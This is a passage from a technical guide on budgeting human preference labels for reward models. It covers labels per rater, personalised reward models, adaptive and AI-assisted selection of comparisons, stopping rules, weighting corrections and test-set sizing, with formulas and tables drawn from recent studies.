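If new raters cost nothing, one label per rater would give the most precise win rate. In practice a team has to find people, screen them and teach them the instructions. Let c_m be the cost of recruiting one rater and c_r the cost of one label, as before. A budget of C dollars then pays for m = C/(c_m + n × c_r) raters, and the rater-related variance is

(σ_R² + σ_e²/n)/m = (c_m + n × c_r)(σ_R² + σ_e²/n)/C.

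This has the same form as the expression for raters per comparison, so the same steps give the number of labels per rater that minimises the variance:

n* = √((c_m/c_r)(σ_e²/σ_R²)).

If recruiting a rater costs $20 and each label costs $1, n* is √(20 × 9), or about 13 labels per rater. The table shows what $36,000 would buy at those prices.

| Labels per rater (n) | Raters (m) | Labels (B) | Standard error without the comparison term, in percentage points |
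|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,714 | 1,714 | 1.08 |
| 5 | 1,440 | 7,200 | 0.62 |
| 13 | 1,090 | 14,170 | 0.56 |
| 30 | 720 | 21,600 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 300 | 30,000 | 0.85 |
| 300 | 112 | 33,600 | 1.36 |

Precision is nearly the same for anywhere from 5 to 30 labels per rater. If each label also covers a new comparison, the formula uses σ_P² + σ_e² in place of σ_e², and n* rises slightly, to 15.

The square root makes n* fairly insensitive to errors in its inputs, which helps because the rater value of 0.02 is an assumption. If the true value were 0.005, n* would be 27 instead of 13. Cheaper labels also raise n*, to 42 at 10 cents per label and $20 per recruit.

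Some projects take far more labels from each person than the formula gives. *Skywork-Reward-V2* used fewer than 20 trained raters, who together produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, an average of roughly 4,000 or more each. For n* to be that high, recruiting one person would have to cost about 1.8 million times as much as a label. But the formula doesn't apply when raters extend the designers' judgement, and some of the Skywork raters were the paper's authors.

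### A theorem that favours one label per rater

The same pattern appears in the theory of reward models. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, studied how well a model trained on labels from m raters predicts the preferences of the whole population, including people who gave no labels. They proved a limit on the gap between the model's average penalty on the collected labels and its average penalty across the population. With probability at least 1 − δ,

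gap ≤ [g + √(g² + 18 × g × m × (v_w/n + v_b))] / (3m).

Here g is ln(2/δ), about 3.7 if the team accepts a 5% chance that the limit fails. The within-person variance, v_w, measures how much the penalty varies from label to label for the same person, averaged over people. The between-person variance, v_b, measures how much people's average penalties differ. It is large when a model predicts most people well and a minority badly. The researchers capped and rescaled the penalty to lie between 0 and 1.

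With many raters, the limit is close to √(2g(v_w/B + v_b/m)), which has the same two divisors as the rater-related part of the win-rate formula. Extra labels from the same people reduce only the within-person term, v_w/B, so with a fixed number of raters the limit has a floor set by v_b and m.

With borrowed values of 0.18 for v_w and 0.02 for v_b, 10,000 labels and δ = 5%, the limit is 0.054 for 100 raters, 0.018 for 1,000 and 0.012 for 10,000. Collecting unlimited labels from the 100 raters would lower their limit only to a floor of 0.053.

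For a fixed B, v_w/B is constant, while v_b/m falls with every additional rater. The limit is therefore lowest when each rater gives only one label (n = 1 and m = B). Barreto and colleagues draw this conclusion, though they accept that recruiting so many people may not be feasible.

The formula above applies to a model chosen before seeing the data. A second theorem covers models chosen by training. Its formula depends on m and n in the same way, but adds a term for how many distinct models the training could produce. A model that can distinguish between people has more possible forms, so if everyone agrees, it may need more labels than an ordinary model to do equally well.

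The theorem limits only the gap between a reward model's performance on the training labels and its performance in the population. A model that ignores individual differences could have a tiny gap and still predict badly on both. So for a team that wants to fit individuals, the advice to take one label per rater doesn't address the harder part of the problem, which is predicting each person's preferences well.

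### Why one label cannot reveal a person's tastes

Suppose response A is one unit longer and one unit more formal than response B, and a rater picks A. The rater might like long answers, formal answers or both. Someone who gives length a weight of 2 and formality a weight of −1 scores A higher by 2 − 1 = 1, and picks it 73% of the time. Someone with the opposite weights, −1 and 2, also picks A 73% of the time. Telling these two people apart takes further comparisons, such as between responses that differ only in length, where the first person would pick the longer one 88% of the time and the second 27%.

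Training a separate reward model for each person would need a great many labels. Personalised reward models reduce the number by sharing most of their parameters. In the model that Barreto and colleagues propose, person h's score for a response is

score = w_h1 × φ_1 + w_h2 × φ_2 + … + w_hd × φ_d.

A neural network calculates d reward features, φ_1 to φ_d, from the prompt and response. These features are the same for everyone, but each person h has their own weights, w_h1 to w_hd. Training fits the features and the raters' weights together, using all the raters' labels. For a new user, the team freezes the features and fits only the d weights by ordinary logistic regression.

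*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) and *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) proposed nearly the same structure at about the same time. In the second paper's tests, a separate model for each user needed about 25 times as much data per user to perform as well as the factored model.

Another way to share information is variational preference learning (VPL), described in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024). VPL trains a second network to turn several of a person's labels into a short numerical code for that person's tastes, which the reward model uses as an extra input. Apart from ordinary preference data, the method needs only several labels from the same person, which a team already has if raters work in batches. *Swap-guided Preference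 Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also builds a code from a few comparisons, then trains the language model to vary its responses according to the code.

All these methods need more than one label from each person. Barreto and colleagues connect their theorem to their model by treating the fitting of a person's weights as part of the model. The model then draws a fresh set of labels from each person before making a prediction. Those labels don't count towards n in the theorem, but a team has to pay for them. If fitting takes 30 labels, a design with n = 1 needs 31 labels per rater.

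### How many labels a new user has to give

Barreto and colleagues tested their model on UltraFeedback, a dataset with 60,829 training examples. They replaced the dataset's preferences with those of synthetic raters, which judged responses on 13 properties that a program can calculate, such as length, share of adverbs and number of words repeated from the prompt. Each rater liked or disliked each property, which allows 8,192 different raters, and always chose the response with the better total. The reward model was not given the 13 properties, so it had to learn its own features.

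By default, 60 raters supplied the training labels. The researchers then fitted weights for 500 new users and tested how often the model predicted their choices. The table gives the results for a model with 32 features.

| Labels from each new user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 50 | 77.7% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

A single reward model shared by all raters reached 62.6%. The personalised model did worse than that with five labels or fewer. Most of its gain came by about 30 labels, although the figure for 30 has a wide margin of error (±7.9 points).

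The training data had to record who gave each label. Fitting individual weights to the shared model's features gave 62.9% with ten labels per user, hardly better than the shared model alone. Two general-purpose language models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, did no better than chance when given ten of a user's earlier choices in the prompt. The researchers suggest that these models defaulted to their existing criteria for a good answer, which had little to do with adverbs or repeated words.

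Real users may need to give more or fewer labels than the synthetic raters, who always chose consistently. The more inconsistent users are, the more labels they will need to give. By a standard formula from information theory, a person who chose against their own taste 15% of the time would have to give about 2.6 times as many labels to supply the same information.

Fewer labels per rater may be enough if raters' tastes fit patterns that a language model has already learned. *P-GenRM* (2026), which tests a personalised reward model on Chatbot Arena users, reports 59.8% accuracy with one preference pair per user, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. Three labels might be enough to show that someone prefers brief answers to chatty ones, but they are too few to reveal 13 independent tastes.

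Choosing questions well also reduces the number each user has to answer. After each answer, Shenfeld and colleagues look for the pair of responses for which predictions differ most across the weights that still fit the user's answers. Fifteen questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. The researchers also found that, with 40 labels per user, using more than about six shared features helped little. More features can describe a person in more detail, but they leave more weights to estimate from the same labels.

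The gains were weaker than in the synthetic experiment when Barreto and colleagues used existing reward models as stand-ins for people. They had eight models for UltraFeedback and ten for another dataset, PersonalLLM. Each in turn served as the new user, with 50 labels, while the others served as the training raters. The personalised model matched or beat the shared one in most cases. Its gains were weaker even though the researchers had removed every comparison on which two or fewer stand-ins disagreed with the majority, which favoured personalisation.

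Barreto and colleagues suspect that the benefit would be larger with real individuals, because each stand-in had learned from many people's pooled preferences and had probably lost some of the differences between those people. That is plausible, but it needs to be tested on people.

### Tests on real people

Bose and colleagues used two datasets of human choices. In the first, from OpenAI's summarisation project, 40 raters had each given thousands of labels on summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers trained the model on 100 or 150 labels from each of 20 raters and gave it 50 labels from each of the other 20. The second dataset, PRISM, had 643 training users and 643 new ones, each with only about four labels for training or fitting. The table shows accuracy on the new people. The PAL method places each person at a point in a space of possible tastes and scores a response by its distance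 from that point.

| Method | Reddit, 100 labels per training rater | Reddit, 150 labels per training rater | PRISM, about 4 labels per training user |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 60.0% | 64.3% | 61.0% |
| VPL | 62.1% | 62.7% | 58.2% |
| PAL | 64.9% | 63.8% | 59.0% |
| LoRe | 66.2% | 66.7% | 71.0% |

On the Reddit data, LoRe's lead over the shared model fell from 6.2 points to 2.4 when each training rater gave 50 more labels, because the shared model improved much faster. Some of the apparent benefit of personalisation with little data may therefore disappear when raters give more labels.

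Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, found hardly any benefit when they used the five most prolific raters from the same project. These raters split on 49% of comparisons, but each sided with the majority 81% to 87% of the time, which left little for a personalised model to add. Nearly all of the eight methods they compared performed about equally well. On synthetic data with strongly opposed users, the methods' performance differed by up to 36%.

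The PRISM result is much more favourable, and harder to explain. LoRe beat the shared model by ten points with four labels, whereas the model of Barreto and colleagues did worse than its shared baseline with five. One possible reason is that LoRe requires a person's weights to be positive or zero and to add up to 1. This rules out many of the weights that would otherwise fit a few labels, but it also prevents the model from representing someone who dislikes a feature that others like.

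*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) is more cautious about PRISM, warning that a failure to find individual differences there could reflect how little data each user supplied. The median was 15 pairs per user, compared with 225 in the paper's sample from Community Alignment. Another team should replicate the 71.0% result before anyone plans a collection around four labels per person.

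The most direct evidence that people notice the difference comes from a small study by Shenfeld and colleagues, in which 28 volunteers each judged 30 pairs of responses. Each volunteer's first 15 choices set their weights, and the last 15 compared GPT-4o's default answers with versions adapted to those weights. Volunteers preferred the adapted version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%), even though the shared features came entirely from simulated users. However, the study compared the adapted answers only with the defaults, not with answers adapted to somebody else, so some of the preference may be for changes that most people would like.

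People with unusual tastes gain most from personalisation, but their preferences are the hardest to learn from a few labels. In tests by Dong and colleagues, one simulated user agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. A separate reward model for that user captured these preferences, while a method that shared information between users captured them only partly. Using the reward model of the most similar existing user was barely better than using the shared model.

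Dong and colleagues also found that tuning a reward model to individuals could lower its scores on safety and reasoning tests, by up to 20% on the synthetic datasets. A team that collects labels for personalisation should therefore keep judging safety and accuracy by a common standard.

### More raters or more labels each

None of these studies on language varies m and n while holding the total number of labels fixed. When Barreto and colleagues increased the number of training raters from 20 to 100, accuracy on new users rose, but they kept the labels per rater about the same, so the total also grew fivefold. Their raters also gave far more than one label each, about 3,200 during training with the default 60 raters.

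*PrefMoE* (2026) holds the total number of labels fixed while varying the pool from 10 to 100 raters, and measures how well the trained controller performs on simulated control tasks. Two methods that can't represent differences between raters got worse as the pool grew. The paper's own method, which sends inputs to different specialised sub-models, performed about the same. This fits the idea that a varied pool needs a model that can use the variety. The result doesn't contradict the theorem of Barreto and colleagues, which concerns predictions for new people, but it gives no sign that adding raters automatically helps.

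Bose and colleagues used similar numbers of labels in their Reddit and PRISM experiments, with 2,000 to 3,000 from 20 people for Reddit and about 2,500 from 643 people for PRISM. Personalisation helped more on PRISM, but the tasks differ too much to attribute this to the number of raters. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which uses the same 40 Reddit raters, reports about 3,750 labelled pairs from each. A researcher could therefore settle the question with the Reddit data alone, by training on 3,000 labels from 10, 20 or 30 raters (300, 150 or 100 labels each) and testing on the same 10 other raters each time.

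For now, about 30 labels per rater is a sensible compromise for a team that wants a reliable population average and may later model individual raters. Collecting 12,000 labels on 12,000 comparisons then takes 400 raters, which costs $8,000 in recruitment at $20 each and gives a standard error of 0.83 percentage points for the win rate. Using 1,200 raters with 10 labels each would reduce the standard error to 0.60 points but raise the recruitment cost to $24,000. With 120 raters giving 100 labels each, recruitment would cost only $2,400, but the standard error would be 1.36 points. Thirty labels is also roughly where accuracy levelled off for new users in the synthetic experiment.

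A team with no interest in individual raters can take fewer labels from each, but it should take at least two, because Shirali and colleagues' correction for pooled labels needs that many.

### Recruiting people whose tastes differ

Hiring more raters helps a personalised model only if their tastes differ. Suppose every rater who likes long answers also likes formal ones, in the same proportion. The model can then learn from their labels how much people value the two together, but not how much they value each separately. It would predict poorly for a user who wants long, casual answers, however many such raters the team hired.

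*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) turns this idea into a precise condition for models with shared features and individual weights. The users' weights must together cover every direction in the space of features that could change which response is best for someone. It is enough that no feature or combination of features leaves every user indifferent. With ten features, that simpler requirement takes at least ten users whose weights are not combinations of one another's.

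Kang measures success by regret, the reward a user loses when the system picks a response other than that user's best one. If the condition holds, the total regret of a simple learner that always acts on its current estimates stays below a fixed limit, however long it runs. With data collected in advance, the number of labels needed for an expected regret of ε grows only with log(1/ε), so each tenfold reduction in regret requires the same number of additional labels. If the condition fails, then for every learner in a broad class there is a population in which total regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions.

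The theorems assume a fixed set of users who keep supplying labels, so they don't guarantee good predictions for new users. They also assume that each user's best response beats the second best by at least a fixed margin, which excludes the near-ties common in real comparisons. They are little help in setting n. In Kang's simulation, with ten users and ten features, regret had levelled off by 200,000 interactions, or about 20,000 per user.

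The condition helps explain why the evidence on personalisation is mixed. Kang cites 2025 work by Rezk and colleagues in which models without personalisation often matched or beat personalised ones. Even a large dataset gives a personalised model little to learn if its raters differ in only one or two ways.

Screening raters can accidentally remove the variety of preferences that a personalised model has to learn from. This happens when a team hires people who agree with its designers, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. A team that wants to personalise its model should screen for attention and understanding of the task instead.

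The labels can show how many distinct tastes a pool of raters contains. Shenfeld and colleagues arrange the choices in a table with a row for each rater and a column for each comparison, then use singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the main patterns in a table. In their data, accuracy stopped improving much beyond six features, and the strength of the patterns dropped off at about the same number.

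That check needs several raters to have judged the same comparisons. PRISM has no overlap of this kind, so Shenfeld and colleagues had to add 50 simulated judgements per prompt before they could use it. Bose and colleagues could train on PRISM without overlap because a network that calculates features from the text can link different comparisons. A team can therefore fit a personalised reward model without overlap, but it then has to rely on the network's features to capture where its raters really differ.

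## Sending extra raters to selected comparisons

A team can use extra raters on only some comparisons. If it decides each comparison by a majority of three, it needs the third rater only when the first two disagree, because otherwise the third cannot change the result. When opinion is split 70–30, the first two disagree 42% of the time, so the team reaches the same verdicts with an average of 2.42 labels per comparison instead of 3. A budget of 12,000 labels then covers about 4,960 comparisons instead of 4,000.

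Adaptive collection applies the same idea to a whole dataset:

1. Label every comparison once, or twice if early disagreement will guide the next step, and hold back part of the budget.
2. Train a reward model on these labels, or have an existing model rate the responses.
3. Estimate for each comparison how much another label would be likely to change, such as the winner or the reward model's scores.
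4. Buy a batch of labels where that estimate is highest, from raters who haven't judged those comparisons, then update the estimates and repeat until the reserve runs out.

In the third step, *ActiveLab* (2023) scores labelled and unlabelled examples together, so it requests another label for an old example only when that scores higher than a first label for a new one. This helps prevent excessive relabelling, since a new comparison is usually the better use of a label. *Optimizing Resources for On-the-Fly Label Estimation with Multiple Unknown Medical Experts* (2025) describes a version that handles one item at a time. It consults the two highest-ranked experts first and adds others only while confidence in the combined answer stays below a threshold.

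### What each signal finds

The third step depends on a signal that is available before the team pays for the extra label.

| Signal | What it finds | Why another label may not help |
|---|---|---|
| Small gap between the two reward scores | Comparisons the model expects to be close | The responses may be equally good |
| High uncertainty about the gap | Comparisons unlike those labelled so far | The winner may be clear anyway |
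| Disagreement between the first raters | Mistakes, close calls and divided opinion | People may never agree |
| Prompt features, such as complexity | Kinds of prompt where human labels helped before | The pattern may not hold for new prompts |

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) combines the first two signals by picking the comparison with the largest value of the margin of error minus the size of the estimated score difference. Suppose a model estimates A's score minus B's as 3 ± 2 in one comparison and 0.2 ± 0.5 in another. The first estimate is less certain, but its whole interval (1 to 5) is above zero, so A is the likely winner. The second interval (−0.3 to 0.7) contains zero, so either response could still win. The rule's value is −1 for the first comparison and 0.3 for the second, so the next label goes to the second.

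The savings can be large in theory. For example, 100 comparisons might have nothing in common, with a true score difference of 1 in 99 of them and 0.1 in the other. Ignoring constants and logarithms, getting every winner right takes about 10,000 labels if each label goes to the most uncertain comparison, and about 200 with Zhao and Jun's rule.

Results from experiments with language models are less consistent. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) sampled eight responses to each prompt and chose one of the 28 possible pairs for labelling. Pairs with a small gap between DPO scores produced better models than random pairs, and pairs with a large gap produced worse ones. The model ranked about 55% of the small-gap pairs correctly and 63% of the large-gap pairs, so it had more to learn from the small-gap pairs.

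In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that a rule based on uncertainty did almost no better than random choice. But their rule picked the prompts on which the model's responses were least predictable and then the pairs with the *largest* gaps, which had done worse than random for Yang and colleagues. The result is therefore only weak evidence against small-gap selection. The rule also made each round of selection and training take about 20 times as long, although that matters less when the main cost is paying human raters.

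Both experiments used models as judges, as did *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which compares several ways of choosing pairs. A reward model can give a definite answer even when two responses are nearly equal. Human labels on the same pair might be close to random, so small-gap selection could help less with human raters. These experiments also concern which pairs to label in the first place. The best evidence on getting second opinions for existing labels is still the targeted relabelling by Chen and colleagues, which usually gained less than a point.

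### Using AI ratings to choose between two raters and three

Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, tested whether AI ratings can identify comparisons that need fewer human raters. They took 100 prompts from PRISM, each with two responses, and had 94 people in the United States rate the responses from 1 to 100. About half the participants read the responses, and the others heard them as synthetic speech. Each response received 8 to 10 ratings in each format, and the panel's winner was the response with the higher average. GPT-4o also rated each response ten times.

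They then sorted the prompts into five bands by the gap between the AI ratings of the two responses. The table shows how often a single person's ratings favoured the panel's winner, and the average number of people needed before adding more no longer changed the result.

| Text: AI gap | One rater matches panel | Raters until stable | Speech: AI gap | One rater matches panel | Raters until stable |
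|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 49% | 3.3 | 0–1 | 52% | 3.3 |
| 3–5 | 56% | 3.1 | 1–2 | 57% | 3.4 |
| 5–11 | 59% | 2.9 | 2–4 | 54% | 4.0 |
| 11–23 | 64% | 3.0 | 4–9 | 60% | 3.3 |
| 23–74 | 78% | 2.0 | 9–82 | 76% | 2.3 |

Broukhim and colleagues suggest two raters when the AI gap exceeds 23 points for text or 9 for speech, and three otherwise. They put the saving at about 33% on prompts that get two raters, but only a fifth of prompts qualify, so the overall saving is about 7%. With 12,000 labels, the rule would cover about 4,290 comparisons, instead of 4,000 with three raters each. That is an improvement, but the study doesn't compare the rule with collecting one label on each of 12,000 comparisons.

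Each band has only about 20 prompts, and the researchers chose the cut-offs on the same prompts they used to estimate the saving. The panel's winner was also unstable. On a subset of 30 prompts, two random halves of a panel picked the same winner only 54% of the time for text and 56% for speech. The low match rates in the narrow bands may therefore mean there was no dependable winner to match, and then a third rater would add little. The wide gaps are more useful because they show where a team can safely save a label.

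### Sending some comparisons to a model

Another way to save human labels is to have a model judge some comparisons alone. *Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024), which the research institute Ai2 published together with MultiPref, describes a method for choosing those comparisons. Every comparison in MultiPref has labels from people and from GPT-4, so the researchers could build many datasets that mixed the two in different ways. They trained reward models on such datasets and scored the models on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. They then fitted a regression to predict the score from which kinds of comparison used human labels, for instance those with long prompts or similar responses. They used the regression to search for the best mixture without training a model on every candidate.

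The best mixture for MultiPref used human labels for about 37% of comparisons and scored higher than using human labels for all of them. Human labels helped most on prompts with moderate safety concerns or moderately complex requests. Miranda suggests that simple cases may not need human labels, while the most complex may be as hard for people as for models.

However, the researchers used RewardBench both to tune the mixture and to measure its success. The 37% also depends on how well GPT-4 judged these comparisons, so a team with a newer model would need to measure its own figure. A higher benchmark score doesn't show that the labels represent the public, and a model's label is only a guess at how opinion splits.

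Routing is easier to justify when questions have right answers. *CoAct* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) has a model solve each mathematics or physics problem several times. It usually keeps the model's own label when most attempts reach the same answer, and sends the problems with the least agreement to a human or other trusted judge. Because a model can repeat the same mistake, it also sends the judge some problems that the model answers consistently but that look unlike those it is known to have solved. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this raised one model's accuracy from 23.5% to 43.6% in four rounds, compared with 39.4% for the best competing selection method. But the competitors trained only on the trusted labels, so part of CoAct's advantage over them may come from having more data.

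Xu and colleagues also prove a bound in which N model labels with error rate ε add as much as N × (1 − 2ε)² correct ones. By that formula, 4,000 model labels add as much as 1,440 correct labels if 20% are wrong, and as much as 40 if 45% are wrong. The proof assumes that errors fall equally in both directions. If a model always picks the longer response, its errors all favor longer responses, and adding more of its labels strengthens that bias.

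*Skywork-Reward-V2* combines human and model labels on a much larger scale. People fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, and an automatic process curated tens of millions more. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the initial set brought almost no improvement, and the extra data became useful only after curation.

### Evidence for spreading labels evenly

The strongest evidence against concentrating labels comes from *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (Wen, Zhang and Tan, 2026), a study of emotion in conversations. The study used three datasets in which three raters had each chosen an emotion for every line of dialogue. A program received some of the votes on one line and predicted how the three raters would vote on the next.

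The researchers compared two ways of spending an average of 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 or 2.5 labels per line. The even design spread the labels as equally as possible across lines, while the concentrated design gave some lines three labels and the others none. The program predicted better with the even design in all 15 combinations of dataset and budget, significantly so in 14. At one label per line, the even design raised the probability that the program gave to the actual votes by about 41%, 28% and 4% on the three datasets (geometric averages).

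In a separate test that suggests why, Wen and colleagues measured how much other people's votes on a line helped predict one more rater's vote on it. The second vote helped only 32% to 38% as much as the first. This supports labeling every item once before labeling any item twice, and preference labels probably show similar diminishing returns.

The 15–0 result applies only partly to adaptive collection, because the concentrated design left many lines with no votes and had no rule for finding the lines where extra votes would help most. An adaptive team labels every comparison once and concentrates only the labels it has held in reserve. The task also differs from training a reward model, which can learn about an unlabelled comparison from similar ones.

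Wen and colleagues also tested targeted designs. One learned to predict, from features available before labelling, how much each extra vote would help. It beat even spreading at all five budgets on two datasets, but did worse at all five on the third, where the features predicted little. Simple rules based on the program's uncertainty mostly made no difference, and some made results worse. The learned rule also had to be trained on a separate set of lines with complete votes. A team could use its pilot data for this training. If targeting doesn't help there, spreading the reserve evenly is the better choice.

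### When to stop asking

The main danger in adaptive collection is a rule that keeps adding raters until a winner is clear. If people persistently disagree about a comparison, more labels will never produce agreement. Reaching 95% confidence in the winner takes about 20 labels for a 70–30 split but about 380 for a 55–45 split. Five comparisons with a 55–45 split could therefore use up nearly all of a 2,000-label reserve, and the team would learn only that each had a slight favourite.

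Zhao and Jun's method has this weakness. Their theory assumes that no two responses are exactly tied, and distinguishing two responses whose scores differ by ε takes about 1/ε² labels. When the difference is 0.01, it takes roughly 10,000 labels to establish that 50.25% of people prefer A.

A better rule also stops when the team knows that opinion is divided. The team calculates a 95% interval for the share of people who prefer A. If the whole interval is on one side of 50%, the team declares a winner. If the whole interval is between 25% and 75%, the team calls the comparison divided, because at least a quarter of people probably prefer each option. Otherwise the team collects more labels, up to a fixed limit. The table shows this rule with checks after 6 and 24 labels, using Wilson's formula, which suits small samples.

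| Votes for A and B | 95% interval for A's share | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 3–3 | 19–81% | Uncertain, so collect 18 more |
| 6–0 | 61–100% | Stop, A wins |
| 12–12 | 31–69% | Stop, opinion is divided |
| 17–7 | 51–85% | Stop, A wins |
| 15–9 | 43–79% | Stop at the limit and record the votes |

Votes of 3–3 and 12–12 are both even, but after only six labels, A's true share could still be 20% or 80%. Checking twice raises the chance of a false winner, to about 9% for an exactly even comparison. A team that needs a lower rate can use wider intervals. A 12–12 vote also doesn't show whether the division is lasting. Testing that requires the repeated judgments described for the pilot.

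A reserve of 2,000 labels would settle fewer than 100 comparisons if each took up to 24 labels. That may be worthwhile for a disputed safety policy, where how raters split matters. For ordinary training data, it is more sensible to stop at three raters and record a 2–1 vote as 2–1.

### Correcting for selective sampling

Choosing comparisons for extra labels makes the collected labels unrepresentative. Suppose a team wants model A's win rate on 10,000 comparisons. On 2,000 of them, an AI judge rates the two responses as close, and people prefer A half the time. On the other 8,000, people prefer A 80% of the time, so the true win rate is 74%. The team asks one person about each close comparison and one person about each of a random quarter of the rest. A wins only 65% of the resulting 4,000 labels, because half of them come from close comparisons.

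The team can correct this by weighting each label by one divided by the comparison's chance of selection. Small-gap labels get a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 4, which gives (2,000 × 0.50 + 8,000 × 0.80)/10,000, or 74%. Unequal weights reduce precision, so the estimate from these 4,000 labels is about as precise as one from 2,940 equally weighted labels.

The correction works only if every comparison had some chance of being selected and the team recorded that chance. If a rule selects only the comparisons with the smallest gaps, no weighting can make up for the ones it leaves out. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) therefore lets a team set a minimum probability for every pair and then optimises the rest within a budget. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) also assigns labels at random with known probabilities, chosen to make the final estimate as precise as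 possible for the money.

Stopping rules cause a bias that these weights don't remove. If 70% of raters prefer A and a third rater is added only when the first two disagree, the average vote share for A across comparisons is 73%. This is because voting stops at 100% or 0% when the first two raters agree, and they agree on A more often than on B. The simplest fix is to estimate win rates and disagreement from the labels that every comparison received before any selection, and to use later labels only for verdicts and training.

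Adaptive selection can also invalidate the error margins of a trained reward model, because the usual formulas assume that earlier answers didn't influence which comparisons came next. To keep their guarantee, Zhao and Jun's full algorithm collects new labels on all the comparisons chosen in its main phase and fits the final model only to those, which roughly doubles the number of labels that phase requires. Their simpler method skips this step. Most teams would probably skip it too and check the model on a randomly chosen test set instead.

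## Sizing a test set

Training data has to cover enough different prompts for a reward model to generalise, which favours one rater per comparison. A test set only has to estimate a few numbers, such as a win rate or a ranking, precisely enough to support a decision. The best split between prompts and raters depends on which numbers the team needs, and published advice seems to conflict largely because researchers measured different things. One group at Google recommends a single rating per item, while another that includes Google researchers says tests often need more than ten.

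### How many labels a win rate needs

Lee gives a standard formula for tests in which people choose between two models' responses. If model A's true win rate is 50% plus δ, about 2.63/δ² labels give a 90% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. Detecting a win rate of 56% takes about 731 labels, and detecting 53% takes about 2,900. Of 34 pairs of models with at least 200 labels in Chatbot Arena, six had win rates within 10 points of 50%, and a typical pair among those six needed about 500 labels. An inconclusive result from a smaller test is therefore poor evidence that two models are equally good.

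It is safer to set δ to the smallest difference that would change the team's decision than to follow Lee's suggestion of estimating it from a pilot of 30 to 100 labels. A win rate of 56% from 50 labels has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so the team can't tell from it whether they need 200 labels or 20,000.

The formula also assumes that labels are independent. Lee checked whether repeated prompts in Chatbot Arena broke this assumption and found almost no effect, but didn't check repeated raters. With the illustrative variance components, 120 raters would need about 1,300 labels to have a 90% chance of detecting a 56% win rate if each comparison had one rater, or about 1,900 if each had three. A team with 58 raters could never reach a 90% chance, however many labels it collected, because differences between raters would leave too much uncertainty.

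*Dynamic Human Evaluation for Relative Model Comparisons* (Thorleiksdóttir, Renggli and colleagues, 2021) found the same advantage for single labels with real crowdworkers. Ten people judged each of 500 pairs of sentences from two text generators, and the researchers simulated several designs by sampling from these labels. Each simulated test stopped once a statistical bound put one generator ahead with 99.9% confidence. The table shows the results for the second of two runs on a difficult comparison.

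| Design | Average number of labels needed |
|---|---|
| One worker per pair | 281 |
| Two workers, plus a third if they disagree | 430 |
| Majority of five | 668 |
| Majority of seven | 954 |

Checking the bound after every verdict lowers the true confidence below 99.9%, but this affects all four designs. The pattern arises because majority votes don't widen a lead enough to make up for the extra labels they use. If one model wins 60% of single labels on every comparison, it wins 68% of five-person votes. By Lee's formula, the team would need 263 single labels or 79 five-person votes, which take 395 labels.

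### Why one rating per item gave steadier rankings

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, studied how to rank machine translation systems. Professional translators marked errors in translations of 181 documents, and a formula turned the errors into scores. The study covered 15 English-to-German systems and 13 English-to-Chinese systems, and three translators rated every output.

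The researchers then simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of the ratings. They measured how often a repeat study would support the first study's conclusions, meaning that every significant difference between two systems in the first study has the same direction in the second. For both languages, rating n documents once gave consistently more stable rankings than rating n/2 documents twice. Differences between documents evidently added more noise than differences between translators.

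Having the same person rate all the translations of a document roughly doubled stability for English to German, compared with unrestricted assignment. Without this restriction, a system can look worse because a harsh rater happened to get more of its outputs. Preference tests of two models mostly avoid this problem because each rater sees both responses. In a test of several models, a team could give one rater all the pairs from a prompt.

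Riley and colleagues compared only one and two ratings per item, using professional raters, and they warn that the balance may differ for other tasks or less experienced raters. Their result is still good evidence for a preference test that produces a ranking, because it comes from real outputs whose quality varied between documents.

### When more than ten raters help

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied a different kind of test, used to find which of two models gives answers closer to people's own. A team might use such a test to choose between two AI judges.

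Their simulator first draws the shares of people who would choose each possible answer to an item, using a distribution fitted to a real dataset. It then draws K human votes and K answers from each model. Model A answers with the same probabilities as people do, while model B's probabilities include some random noise, so A should score better. The researchers tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 labels and values of K from 1 to 500, with four metrics:

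- Accuracy is the share of items on which the model's most common answer matches people's most common answer.
- Total variation adds up the differences between the model's share and people's share for each answer.
- Wins counts the items on which one model has a smaller total variation than the other. It isn't a preference win rate, because nobody chooses between the models' responses.
- KL divergence also measures the distance between two sets of shares, with a heavy penalty when a model rarely gives an answer that many people choose.

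The table shows the smallest budget that was enough to detect the difference when noise made up 30% of model B's probabilities. The best value of K at that budget is in brackets.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Total variation | Wins | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (200) |
| DICES, safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) | 1,000 (20) | 1,000 (300) |
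| D3code, offensiveness | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) | 2,500 (60) | 1,000 (100) |
| Tweets about jobs, question 1 | 250 (1) | 250 (40) | 250 (1) | 250 (1) |
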